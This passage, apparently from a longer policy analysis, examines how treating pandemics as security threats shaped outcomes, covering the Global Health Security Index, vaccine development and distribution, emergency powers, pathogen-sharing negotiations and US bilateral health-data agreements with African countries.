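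Much of this failure came from the way researchers measured deaths. Preparedness itself raises the reported toll, because a country with good laboratories and death certificates counts more of its dead. Rich countries also have older populations, and COVID-19 killed mainly the old. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, showed that timing also mattered in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between index scores and death rates was 0.52. By the end of 2020 it had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's makers expected. Several countries in eastern Europe had largely escaped the first wave but suffered badly in later ones.

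*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compared countries' preparedness scores with their deaths 300 days after each country's first case. Before any correction, a 10 per cent higher score was associated with about 3 per cent more reported deaths. It was associated with 7 per cent fewer deaths after correcting for missing data, and 10 per cent fewer after also correcting for age. Only the last association was statistically significant, and only barely.

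*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) is the most ambitious defence of the index. It used the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. It divided each country's estimate by the number of people who would have died if each age group had died at the American rate. A ratio above one means that a country did worse than the United States would have done with the same age structure. Before the age correction, countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths. Afterwards, the correlation between score and ratio was −0.39, and among countries of similar income, every five extra points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower.

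Ledesma and colleagues concluded that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths. One of them, Jennifer Nuzzo, had helped to lead the work on the index. Her involvement does not make the result wrong, but the result depends on which estimates of deaths the researchers used. The link between score and deaths disappeared when they replaced the Seattle estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. They attribute this to those estimates relying more heavily on reported deaths. But for countries that do not register most deaths, every such estimate is a model's prediction, which may draw on a country's wealth and social conditions. Some of the link between the index and deaths could therefore come from the models.

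Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided this problem by limiting their sample to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship mostly disappeared within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies. The index seems to measure mainly whether a country is rich and well governed. However, the sample leaves out most of the poorest countries, and splitting it into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect.

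Both studies found that the risk environment mattered more than almost anything else in the index. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, it was the only category still linked to deaths after the change of estimates, and government effectiveness was the component with the strongest link. Preparedness programmes mostly pay for laboratories, plans and training, which do little to make a government effective.

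The United States is the clearest example of a country whose leaders failed to use its capacity. By the GHS Index project's own account, 62 countries had lower ratios than the United States, which it had ranked first. Ledesma and colleagues blame uncoordinated state responses, rules that delayed testing, and contradictory messages from officials. Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked playing the danger down. An index built from public documents can record that a country has a plan, but it cannot predict whether the president will follow it. The GHS Index (2022) team identified governance and social polarisation as factors its first edition had missed.

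Australia and New Zealand, which did far better, closed their borders to almost all foreigners. The WHO generally advises against such closures, and the index gave countries no credit for being able to carry them out.

### A hundred days at the Security Council

On 23 March 2020, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that the world could deal with the virus. According to Gowan's *The UN at Crossroads of COVID-19*, Security Council diplomats began talks in early April on a resolution endorsing the appeal, and the resolution looked like an opportunity to signal common purpose. The Council adopted it on 1 July, 100 days after the appeal.

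*Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, a commentary in the European Society of International Law's ESIL Reflections, attributes the delay to the dispute between China and the United States over the source and name of the virus, and to the Trump administration's anger at the WHO. Ceasefires had little to do with it. Trump had suspended American payments to the WHO in April. China wanted the text to mention the organisation, and the United States did not. In May France and Tunisia, which had drafted the resolution, suggested referring to "specialized health agencies" without naming the WHO, but the United States rejected that too. According to the commentary, the members ended the stalemate by removing every mention of the WHO and of the International Health Regulations.

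The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2532 on COVID-19 (UN Security Council, 2020). By then the WHO had counted more than 10 million cases and 500,000 deaths (UN News, 2020). The resolution demanded an immediate end to fighting in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda. It also called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, but exempted military operations against Islamic State and al-Qaeda (China Daily, *UN Security Council adopts resolution on COVID-19*, 2020).

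The Security Council used weaker language about COVID-19 than it had about Ebola in 2014. It called the pandemic "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security", words that the UN Charter uses for disputes that states should settle peacefully. According to the legal note *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*, the Council threatened no enforcement measures against anyone who kept fighting. Members refused to name the WHO but endorsed it indirectly by citing an earlier General Assembly resolution that recognised its crucial role.

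A month later, *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020), by the conflict-research organisation Crisis Group, judged that the ceasefire appeal had achieved little. An earlier resolution would probably not have changed much because, as Gowan writes, local politics were an obstacle in many of the wars.

During COVID-19, leaders from Macron to Trump told their own citizens that they were at war with the virus, and most people accepted exceptional measures. At the UN, Guterres tried to present the virus as a threat to all of humanity, a move known as macrosecuritization. Neither Washington nor Beijing disputed that the virus was dangerous, but they disagreed about who was to blame. Trump called it the "Chinese virus", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the American army might have brought it to Wuhan. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, no great power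 had blamed another for the disease.

### Vaccines in under a year

The vaccines are the best argument for treating COVID-19 as an emergency. Vaccines usually take a decade or more to develop, but regulators authorised the first ones for COVID-19 within a year of scientists identifying the virus.

In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which its health and defence departments ran together. Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, oversaw the science, and General Gustave Perna, an army logistics officer, oversaw supply. The government's main contribution was to take on the financial risk by paying companies to build production lines and make doses while trials were still running. A vaccine that worked could then ship at once, and taxpayers would bear the loss on one that failed. Military contracting officers handled many of the purchases. Officials used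 the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to give vaccine makers priority for materials, and military planners organised deliveries by commercial carriers.

American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the month, but health workers gave fewer than three million doses. Most of the delay happened in the states and their hospitals, after the planners had handed over the doses.

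Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, between December 2020 and December 2021. That was about 63 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. They fitted a transmission model to each country's excess deaths and compared the results with a simulation without vaccines. When they used only officially reported deaths, the estimate was 14.4 million.

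These figures are probably too high. The model assumes that people would have mixed just as much without vaccines, but governments would have kept restrictions for longer. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues made a much lower estimate of about 2.5 million deaths prevented by October 2024 (range 1.4 to 4.0 million), according to HealthDay's *Study Estimates COVID-19 Vaccinations Prevented More Than 2.5 Million Deaths* (2025). Even 1.4 million deaths prevented would be a very large benefit.

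Vaccination was also cheap. In *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) put the worldwide cost of developing, making and delivering the vaccines at $79.4 billion, and the return on each dollar at between about $60 and $809. The range is wide because they used two methods of valuing life and health. They took their figures for deaths from Watson's model, which two of them had worked on. If Ioannidis is right, the return would be several times smaller, though still excellent.

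It is less certain how much of this was due to the security approach. The Pentagon's research agency had given Moderna a grant of up to $25 million for messenger RNA work in 2013, when few others would pay for it, and Congress approved pandemic money unusually quickly. But Pfizer took no US government money for development, only a large order, and its partner BioNTech had support from the German government. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce sat in the business ministry under a venture capitalist, and the country's civilian health service vaccinated people faster than the United States did in the winter of 2020–21. The successful programmes all had a government willing to pay for vaccines that might fail. A sense of national danger made that spending easier to justify, but military involvement was not essential.

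### Who received the doses

The contracts that governments signed to get vaccines quickly also determined who would get them first. Anthony So and Joshua Woo of Johns Hopkins counted the orders governments had placed by mid-November 2020, before any regulator in Europe or North America had authorised a vaccine. Just over half of the 7.48 billion doses were for high-income countries, which had 14 per cent of the world's people. Canada had reserved enough to vaccinate its population several times over.

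COVAX was supposed to prevent this. The WHO and two vaccine charities set it up in 2020 to buy doses in bulk and divide them fairly, and it aimed to cover 20 per cent of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021. Watson and colleagues give the following picture for 8 December 2021, with deaths estimated from excess mortality:

| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated (%) | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people | Further deaths preventable at 40% coverage |
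|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8 | 66.2 | 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1 | 37.0 | 51,110 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8 | 22.2 | 347,500 |
| Low | 3.6 | 2.7 | 200,000 |

The 40 per cent in the last column was the WHO's vaccination target for every country by the end of 2021, and 96 countries and territories missed it. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting it would have prevented 599,300 more deaths, and meeting COVAX's lower target would have prevented 156,900. In low-income countries, meeting the WHO target would have more than doubled the number of lives vaccines saved.

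The shortfall had several reported causes. Some countries took a larger share of the supply, manufacturers did not meet their contracts with COVAX, and doses arrived unpredictably and close to their expiry dates. Many people also did not want the vaccine. Both rich and poorer countries put themselves first. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and India stopped most exports in the spring of 2021, when the Delta variant was killing huge numbers of Indians. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia, which had few COVID-19 cases.

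Watson and colleagues' calculation adds doses for poor countries without taking any from rich ones. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, modelled what would have happened if 152 countries had shared the doses that actually existed. They found that full sharing from the start would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39 per cent in low-income countries but risen by 22 per cent in high-income countries, unless the high-income countries had kept their restrictions for longer.

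A health minister in a rich country therefore faced a conflict of interest, and in a national emergency, politics would almost certainly lead them to put their own country first. Moore and colleagues also modelled a compromise in which rich countries would offer vaccines to everyone over 65 and then share the rest. Of the rules they modelled, this one and full sharing produced the largest gains. Waiting to share until everyone over 40 had been vaccinated lost most of the benefit, because by then the virus had spread widely through many poor countries.

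*Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access* (Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole, 2023) found that dividing the available doses equally would not have been enough to end the pandemic, and that the world would also have needed to vaccinate about a third more people. All these models make optimistic assumptions about delivery. Moore and colleagues, for example, considered only supply, but a clinic without refrigerators or staff could not have used its full share.

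Defenders of advance purchasing fairly argue that it made more vaccines available to share, and sooner. That justifies paying early, but not taking delivery of enough doses for young adults and boosters while nurses in Africa had none. Governments combined early funding and priority delivery in the same contracts because they were buying protection for their own people.

### Emergency powers after the emergency

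The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted more than 100 countries that declared emergencies and more than 150 that restricted public gatherings. Lockdowns confined billions of people to their homes for part of 2020 and interrupted HIV, tuberculosis and malaria services.

Most of the formal emergency powers have ended. Ten European states notified the Council of Europe that they were suspending some of their obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights, and all ten suspensions are over. Britain's main coronavirus law expired in March 2022, France let its emergency regime lapse that summer, and the United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. No equally clear count exists for the rest of the world. The European count makes the record look better than it is because it omits Hungary, whose emergency caused the most alarm but which never notified a suspension.

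In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. It repealed that law in June, but the government declared a new emergency in the autumn and, as that one was about to expire in 2022, another because of the war in Ukraine. Thai authorities used an emergency decree meant for the pandemic to charge more than a thousand people who had joined political protests. In the United States, officials used a public health order to expel migrants at the Mexican border about 2.8 million times between March 2020 and May 2023, and continued long after the virus was spreading throughout the country. President Biden's administration kept the order for more than two years, partly because courts stopped it from ending the policy sooner.

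The Copenhagen scholars' worry about emergency politics was justified in some countries and too pessimistic in others. Emergency powers tended to end where legislatures had set an expiry date and to survive where governments had another use for them. Data from contact-tracing apps followed a similar pattern in a few countries.

The pandemic also left some public health officials with less power than they had before it. By September 2021, at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently limited their authority, according to Kaiser Health News. Some of the laws stopped officials from ordering quarantines or requiring masks. The legislators were reacting to real overreach as well as to misinformation, but their laws will also apply to a future disease much deadlier than COVID-19.

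### Panic and neglect

Officials at the World Bank and elsewhere had long described spending on outbreaks as a cycle of panic and neglect. The health post at the American National Security Council, first held by Ken Bernard, went through the same cycle. President George W. Bush's administration abolished it in 2001, then brought Bernard back to work on biodefence after the anthrax attacks that autumn. The Obama administration folded his old office into another in 2009 and set up a new one after the Ebola epidemic. The first Trump administration dissolved the new office in 2018. Congress created a White House pandemic office in 2022, and the second Trump administration left it nearly empty.

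The United States had recently ranked first in the Global Health Security Index when COVID-19 arrived, but its national stockpile was short of masks. The government had handed out about 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and had not replaced most of them. In March 2020 the stockpile held roughly 12 million usable ones, against an estimated need of up to 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic.

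After COVID-19, the WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year in outside funding to prepare for the next pandemic. Donors created the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help provide it. By the end of 2023, they had pledged about $2 billion in total, less than a fifth of the estimated need for one year.

The cuts extended to vaccines in August 2025, when the American health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years, so ordinary neglect does not explain the decision. The pandemic, with its mandates and quarrels over side effects, had made his cause much more popular. The security approach produced the technology quickly but did not build enough public support to protect it afterwards.

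### The United States leaves the WHO

Trump gave formal notice of withdrawal from the WHO in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it on his first day in office. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered a second withdrawal, which took effect on 22 January 2026. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it required a year's notice and payment of all dues before any withdrawal. The government gave the notice but left about $260 million unpaid, according to the WHO's figures. The United States had been the largest contributor, and the WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The remaining members meanwhile adopted the Pandemic Agreement without the United States.

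Trump's order accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic and of giving way to political pressure from its members. These accusations have some basis. In January 2020 the organisation publicly praised China's openness while its officials complained in private that China was withholding information, as recordings obtained by the Associated Press later showed. It was also slow to accept that the virus spread through the air.

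The WHO flattered China largely because it could not compel the government to cooperate and needed its permission to send investigators to Wuhan. A WHO with the power to inspect Chinese laboratories would also need the power to inspect American ones, and the American government had already rejected much milder amendments to the International Health Regulations.

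## Pathogen samples, health data and who benefits from sharing them

The government of the country where a new disease appears controls the first samples. Laboratories need samples, or at least the pathogen's genetic sequence, to design tests, drugs and vaccines. Most of the companies that make these products are in rich countries, though some large ones are in India and China, and they usually supply the customers who paid first. A poor country can report an outbreak, send its virus abroad and then have to wait for a vaccine until richer countries have had enough, as many poor countries had to wait during COVID-19.

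This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. American government scientists developed the Ebola drug ansuvimab from an antibody in the blood of a survivor of the 1995 outbreak in Kikwit, Congo. It reduced deaths in a trial in eastern Congo, and American regulators approved it in 2020. MSF has since complained that most of the supply sits in an American stockpile while patients in African outbreaks go without.

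### Indonesia stops sending its viruses

Countries have routinely shared influenza samples since 1952, when the WHO set up a network of laboratories. National laboratories send samples to a few specialised centres, which in 2006 were in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia. Scientists there track how the virus is changing, choose strains for the next vaccine and pass them to manufacturers free of charge. Governments rarely argued over this arrangement for half a century, although few people in poor countries received flu vaccines.

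H5N1 bird flu reached people in Indonesia in 2005, and by early 2007 it had killed more people there than in any other country. Around the end of 2006, the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending samples to the WHO's centres after an Australian company used an Indonesian strain to develop an experimental vaccine, which Indonesia expected to be unable to afford. Under WHO guidance from 2005, the centres were supposed to get the originating country's consent before passing its viruses on, but nobody had asked Indonesia. In February 2007 the health ministry signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter, which would help Indonesia produce vaccine in return for samples.

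Supari based her legal argument on the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' sovereign rights over their biological resources. Its drafters were thinking mainly of plants and animals. The International Health Regulations oblige governments to share public health information but do not clearly mention samples, so neither side had a rule that settled the matter.

Supari also suspected that the United States wanted the virus for weapons. She had no evidence for this, but the genetic data on H5N1 had gone into a restricted database at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Rich governments had also spent years calling bird flu a security threat, which made a military purpose easier to suspect.

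Richard Holbrooke, who had taken AIDS to the Security Council in 2000, and the journalist Laurie Garrett wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2008 that Indonesia's claim to own its viruses was extremely dangerous. They were right about the risk, because without samples scientists outside Indonesia could not tell whether the virus was becoming easier to catch or resistant to drugs. Indonesians would probably have been the first to suffer from a missed change. But Indonesia's refusal to share samples got results that decades of cooperation had not. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly called for new terms for sharing influenza viruses, and governments began four years of talks, during which Indonesia sent only a few samples.

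### Elbe on the price of a virus

In *Haggling over Viruses* (2010), Stefan Elbe, who had analysed the securitization of AIDS, blamed the dispute partly on rich countries' response to H5N1. Once their governments treated bird flu as a security threat, he argued, they rushed to stockpile antiviral drugs and reserve vaccine, and the world's factories could not supply everyone. Officials in poorer countries saw that they would miss out, but also that rich countries' preparations depended on fresh samples. Withholding samples would therefore hurt powerful countries for the first time. Indonesia could use its viruses to bargain, and other governments began to judge sample sharing, a long-standing form of cooperation, by what they gained from it.

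The history of seasonal flu supports Elbe's argument. The sharing system was just as unequal before 2005, but it caused no comparable dispute while no minister in Washington or London regarded the samples as vital to national security. However, H5N1 killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, and governments would have wanted a vaccine even if they had not called the disease a security threat. Health ministers in poorer countries had also learned from campaigns over the price of AIDS drugs to fight for access to medicines. Security language probably raised the value of the samples without creating the grievance.

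Elbe presents the dispute as a risk of securitization because it endangered cooperation that protected everyone. To the Indonesian government, securitization looked more like a benefit. Fear of H5N1 gave a middle-income country influence it could not have had over malaria, since no rich government urgently needed Indonesian malaria parasites.

### The 2011 influenza framework

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Governments agreed to treat sharing viruses and sharing benefits as equally important, and they wrote the benefits into contracts. The framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, such as H5N1, but not seasonal strains.

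A vaccine or drug manufacturer that wants such a virus from the WHO's network signs a contract with the WHO and accepts at least two obligations from a list, which includes these:

- Donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as the doses come off the production line.
- Reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.
- Donate antiviral drugs, or reserve them at affordable prices.
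- License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

Companies that use the network also contribute money every year. Together they originally gave $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run. Much of the money pays for laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries.

The contracts have given the WHO a claim on more than 400 million doses of vaccine in a future influenza pandemic. During the 2009 H1N1 pandemic it had to rely on donations, which supplied 78 million doses to 77 countries, mostly after the peak. The framework is a clear improvement on paper, but no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver on time or whether their governments would let the doses leave. Italy blocked a vaccine shipment to Australia in 2021, which is a reason for doubt.

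Technology has also weakened the bargain, because the contract applies to physical virus samples. When H7N9 bird flu appeared in China in 2013, Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence, and laboratories abroad began building vaccine strains from it before any samples arrived. A company that works only from a sequence may have no obligations to the WHO.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

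The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens. Governments left the details to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt it. The agreement is therefore in limbo, but it has not been signed, despite the title of KBIA's American public radio report, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026).

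The main promise, in Article 12, is that in a pandemic emergency each participating manufacturer would give the WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of the vaccines, drugs and tests it was producing against the pathogen, under a binding contract. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, reports that the company would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. The annex still has to define who counts as a participating manufacturer.

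Twenty per cent is much less than poorer countries' share of the world's population, but they would receive it during production instead of after richer buyers had been supplied. The target applies only in a "pandemic emergency", the higher alert level added in 2024, so the Ebola epidemic in Congo would not have triggered it.

Several governments object to this gap. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) writes that some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an ordinary PHEIC but would not promise products at that stage. His employer, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, and his account relies largely on unnamed delegates. One of them told him that countries would not accept a duty to share samples while rich countries refused to share benefits early in an outbreak.

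### An open or a closed database

Negotiators have argued most about who may use the genetic data. Rich countries and drug companies want a database that any scientist can use immediately. Many developing countries want users to register and sign a contract with the WHO before they see the data, and some want that contract to require them to supply cheap products, much as the influenza framework does.

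Advocates of open data point to January 2020, when Chinese scientists made the new coronavirus's genome public and vaccine designers started work within days. David Reddy, who heads the international drug manufacturers' federation, told KBIA that the system "worked incredibly well". Scientists also compare a new virus with human proteins and with other viruses, and restricting access to some of the data would slow that work.

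Developing countries draw the opposite conclusion from the same events. Open sharing produced vaccines quickly but gave the last countries to receive them no claim to a share. Once anyone can download a sequence, the country that shared it can no longer bargain by withholding it. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute says developing countries want "ironclad guarantees" that sharing data now will bring them drugs and vaccines later.

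Registration alone would probably do little harm to research. Scientists already share most influenza and coronavirus sequences through GISAID, a database launched in 2008 partly in response to the Indonesian dispute. Its users must identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and they still deposited millions of coronavirus sequences there. Promising a share of future products is a much larger commitment, and a university researcher who studies how a virus enters cells may have no product to share.

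James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a nonprofit group that works on access to medicines, proposes leaving the data open and attaching the conditions to products. A company that wanted to sell a vaccine in a participating country would first have to sign a contract guaranteeing some fairness in supply. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network replies that this gives up the advantage of setting terms before a company has its vaccine, because afterwards the company can refuse. Her objection is strongest if only poor countries take part, since a manufacturer can ignore a small market. If the European Union made the same contract a condition of sale, few companies could refuse, so the value of Love's plan depends on whether rich governments would impose it on their own suppliers.

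Ramakrishnan reports growing agreement on four steps after a country detects a dangerous pathogen: its scientists assess the risk, the government notifies the WHO, designated institutions make samples and sequences available, and each sample or sequence gets a permanent identifier so that users can trace its origin. Governments have not agreed whether these steps would be legal duties or how quickly countries should notify the WHO. Many rich countries want notification within 24 hours of identification. Other governments do not want to report every new virus their scientists find in a remote animal population before anyone has judged whether it threatens people.

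Governments extended the annex's original deadline of May 2026 by a year. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO reported in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) that governments still meant to finish by the World Health Assembly of May 2027. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), negotiators had made progress on how to share benefits under a legally binding system and on the role of laboratories. Tedros told them that the real deadline was the next pandemic. They will meet again in January, February and March 2027.

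### What the United States wants from its own agreements

The United States is not part of these talks because it has left the WHO. It is instead negotiating with countries one at a time under the America First Global Health Strategy, which the State Department published in September 2025. In it, officials argued that health aid should make America safer, stronger and more prosperous. They wanted to stop outbreaks before they reached the United States and to open markets for American health products. They also wrote that the old programmes had made countries dependent, and that only about 40 per cent of American health aid paid for medical supplies and frontline health workers, with the rest going to technical assistance, management and overheads.

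Cullinan (2026) reports in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called those programmes "inefficient and wasteful". Under the new agreements, money should increasingly go straight to governments. By November 2026 the United States had signed 36 agreements, committing $15.9 billion while its partners committed $10.3 billion, according to KFF's *The Advancing Global Health Annual Program Statement (AGH/APS) Mechanism*.

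Parts of this case are strong. Critics of aid, including many in Africa, had complained for years that American contractors took too much of the money and built clinics that health ministries could not run. A donor that pays for HIV drugs has good reason to check that patients receive them, and PEPFAR had long collected results from individual clinics. A government that has left the WHO needs another source of early warning of outbreaks, though that need results from its own decision to leave.

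The terms on data and samples go beyond checking results. Human Rights Watch assessed seven agreements that the United States signed in late 2025. All seven require the partner to supply data showing that it complies with the Helms Amendment, an American law against using aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. Five refer to separate arrangements for sharing samples and data from potentially epidemic pathogens with the United States. The next table draws on the organisation's detailed analysis, which allAfrica republished.

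| Country | Must share pathogen samples to keep its funding | Terms on health data |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | Yes | Preamble affirms the right to protect personal data under Ethiopian law |
| Kenya | Not reported | Audit data subject to Kenyan law and the data protection commissioner's agreement |
| Liberia | Not reported | "Any data" requested for abortion audits, with no explicit privacy safeguard |
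| Mozambique | Yes | The same, plus American support for a shared health data exchange |
| Nigeria | Yes | "Regulated" access for audits, with no detail on the regulation |
| Rwanda | Yes | "Any data" for abortion audits; data sharing planned for 25 years |
| Uganda | Yes | Must follow Ugandan data protection law; American officials may inspect clinics unannounced |

The agreements leave many details to later negotiations, so it is uncertain whether patients' individual records will leave these countries. Human Rights Watch is concerned that most of the texts do not rule this out, and that none forbids the American government from passing data to drug companies without patients' consent. Secrecy makes this harder to judge. The State Department posted five agreements online in March 2026 and removed them days later. Kenya has been more open. Its health ministry has published both the framework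 and the data-sharing agreement, according to JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026).

The terms for pathogen samples are also unpublished. Emily Bass, a journalist who specialises in AIDS, obtained a draft template that gave the supplying country no guaranteed access to vaccines, drugs or tests developed from its samples. An American official could answer that the country gets treatment for its HIV patients now, which is worth more than a fifth of the supply of a vaccine that may never exist. But the country cannot take back samples or patient records once it has sent them, whereas the United States can cut its funding. Ethiopia, Mozambique and Rwanda may get only 180 days' notice of a cut, and the Americans promise only their best efforts to give that notice.

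The United States is now withholding or threatening to withhold medicines to bargain for viruses and data, whereas Indonesia, in Elbe's account, withheld viruses to bargain for medicines. The United States began from a strong position because it had already cut more than $800 million in health aid to the seven countries.

### Copper, data and three refusals

Zambia, whose HIV programme depended heavily on American money, found that the United States could ask for more than health data in return for aid. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Washington had linked a $1 billion health package to access to Zambia's minerals. Spread over five years, the package comes to $200 million a year, about a third of the American aid Zambia had been receiving. According to Human Rights Watch, a leaked State Department memo argued that the United States would achieve its aims only by showing it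 was ready to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale".

In May, Zambia's foreign minister said the proposed deal was worth up to $2 billion and had stalled over data terms that his government could not accept, according to The Independent (Uganda) (2026). Zambia shelved the agreement after the Americans insisted that it also sign a minerals pact. The article is by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and Chinese companies compete for the same copper, so its commentary calls for caution. Cullinan independently supports the link between minerals and health aid, reporting that Congo and Guinea signed agreements offering the United States favourable access to minerals alongside their health deals. Minerals have nothing to do with detecting outbreaks, and linking them to HIV treatment weakens the claim that the strategy is about health security.

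Zimbabwe withdrew from its talks in February 2026, giving up more than $300 million. Its spokesman, Nick Mangwana, said the United States wanted Zimbabwe's biological resources and data over a long period, promised no access to the resulting vaccines and offered no epidemiological data of its own in return. Supari had made a similar complaint in 2007.

In April, Ghana refused an American offer of $109 million over five years. The deal would have covered 25 years of health data and let ten American entities use the data without asking Ghana for approval each time. Arnold Kavaarpuo, who runs Ghana's Data Protection Commission, described this as outsourcing the country's health data system to a foreign body. Namibia also turned down the terms. These refusals show that African governments could say no, though it was easier for Ghana to give up $109 million over five years than it would be for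 Nigeria to give up $1.8 billion over the same period.

The bilateral deals may also damage the PABS talks. If the American government can get a new virus directly from Uganda or Rwanda, an American company may be able to get it without signing a WHO contract, and other companies will ask why they should accept stricter terms. Moon compares the deals to termites in a house that the negotiators are still building. The harm is only a prediction so far, since governments kept negotiating and reported progress in November.

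### The case in Kenya

Kenya signed the first of the agreements on 4 December 2025. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya $850 million. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2025) quotes the agreement's aims, among them to eliminate HIV, malaria and tuberculosis and to "advance US interests abroad".

Opponents went to court within days. The Consumer Federation of Kenya argued that the agreement broke the country's data protection and health laws. Okiya Omtatah, an opposition senator, added that the government had not consulted the public or parliament. The High Court first barred the transfer of medical and personal data, and on 19 December Justice Chacha Mwita suspended the whole framework, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025).

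The Kenyan doctors' union and several HIV groups asked the court to lift the suspension because it held up money for drugs and staff, the Nation newspaper reported. The court refused but let them join the case. In April 2026 the consumer federation tried to withdraw its petition, and another judge refused because the case concerned the public interest, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Blocks Cofek Bid to Withdraw US-Kenya Health Data Case*.

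The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension on 12 May 2026, and in June a senior Treasury official confirmed that the partnership was under way (Kamau, 2026, *Kenya-US Health Cooperation Deal Worth Ksh 207 Billion Now Takes Effect*). The three appeal judges published their reasons in October. They accepted the government's argument that about 1.4 million Kenyans depended on the services and that some could die if treatment stopped, a harm that no later judgment could undo (allAfrica, 2026, *Kenya: Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal*). They did not decide whether the agreement is constitutional.

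The judges were right that interrupting HIV treatment kills people, but they treated only one of the two possible harms as irreversible. If the framework turns out to be unlawful, a court can stop further transfers of data but cannot undo those already made. The judges could have let the treatment money flow while keeping the transfers on hold, unless the United States had made the money conditional on the data, which is what the critics complain of. Kenyan Digest's *Court of Appeal Lifts Block on KSh328 Billion Kenya-US Health Deal* (2026) reported that a hearing on the framework's legality was due on 30 October 2026, but there was no report of a judgment by the end of November.

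In a separate case on 26 November, the High Court was less willing to accept urgency as a justification. The United States had built a quarantine unit at Laikipia Air Base for Americans exposed to Ebola in Congo and Uganda, and police had killed three people during protests against it. Justice Patricia Nyaundi found that the Kenyan government had acted unconstitutionally by keeping the project secret and excluding nearby residents, according to The Standard's *US-backed Ebola treatment facility illegal, court declares*. "Emergencies may demand urgency," she ruled, "but they do not suspend Constitutional obligations." She halted the unit's construction and operation until the health minister disclosed the project documents, and gave him 45 days to do so.

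## Disease surveillance used for other purposes

Surveillance creep is the use of data or monitoring powers for purposes other than the one that justified them. During COVID-19, police forces and security agencies in several countries obtained data that citizens had provided to help stop the epidemic. Critics of the American health agreements fear that patients' records could also reach people not involved in their treatment.

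Disease surveillance tends to spread to other purposes in steps. In an emergency, a government collects data on who has been near whom and tells people that only health officials will use it. Then someone else, usually the police, finds that the same data would help with a different problem. A law on the new use may follow months later, or never. *Function creep* quotes a definition by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops that calls the change "imperceptibly transformative", though some of the cases below were abrupt.

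COVID-19 tested Elbe's warning about soldiers and intelligence agencies. It also tested a related worry that Kamradt-Scott describes among health professionals, who feared they would lose authority once such agencies took part.

### TraceTogether and the Singapore police

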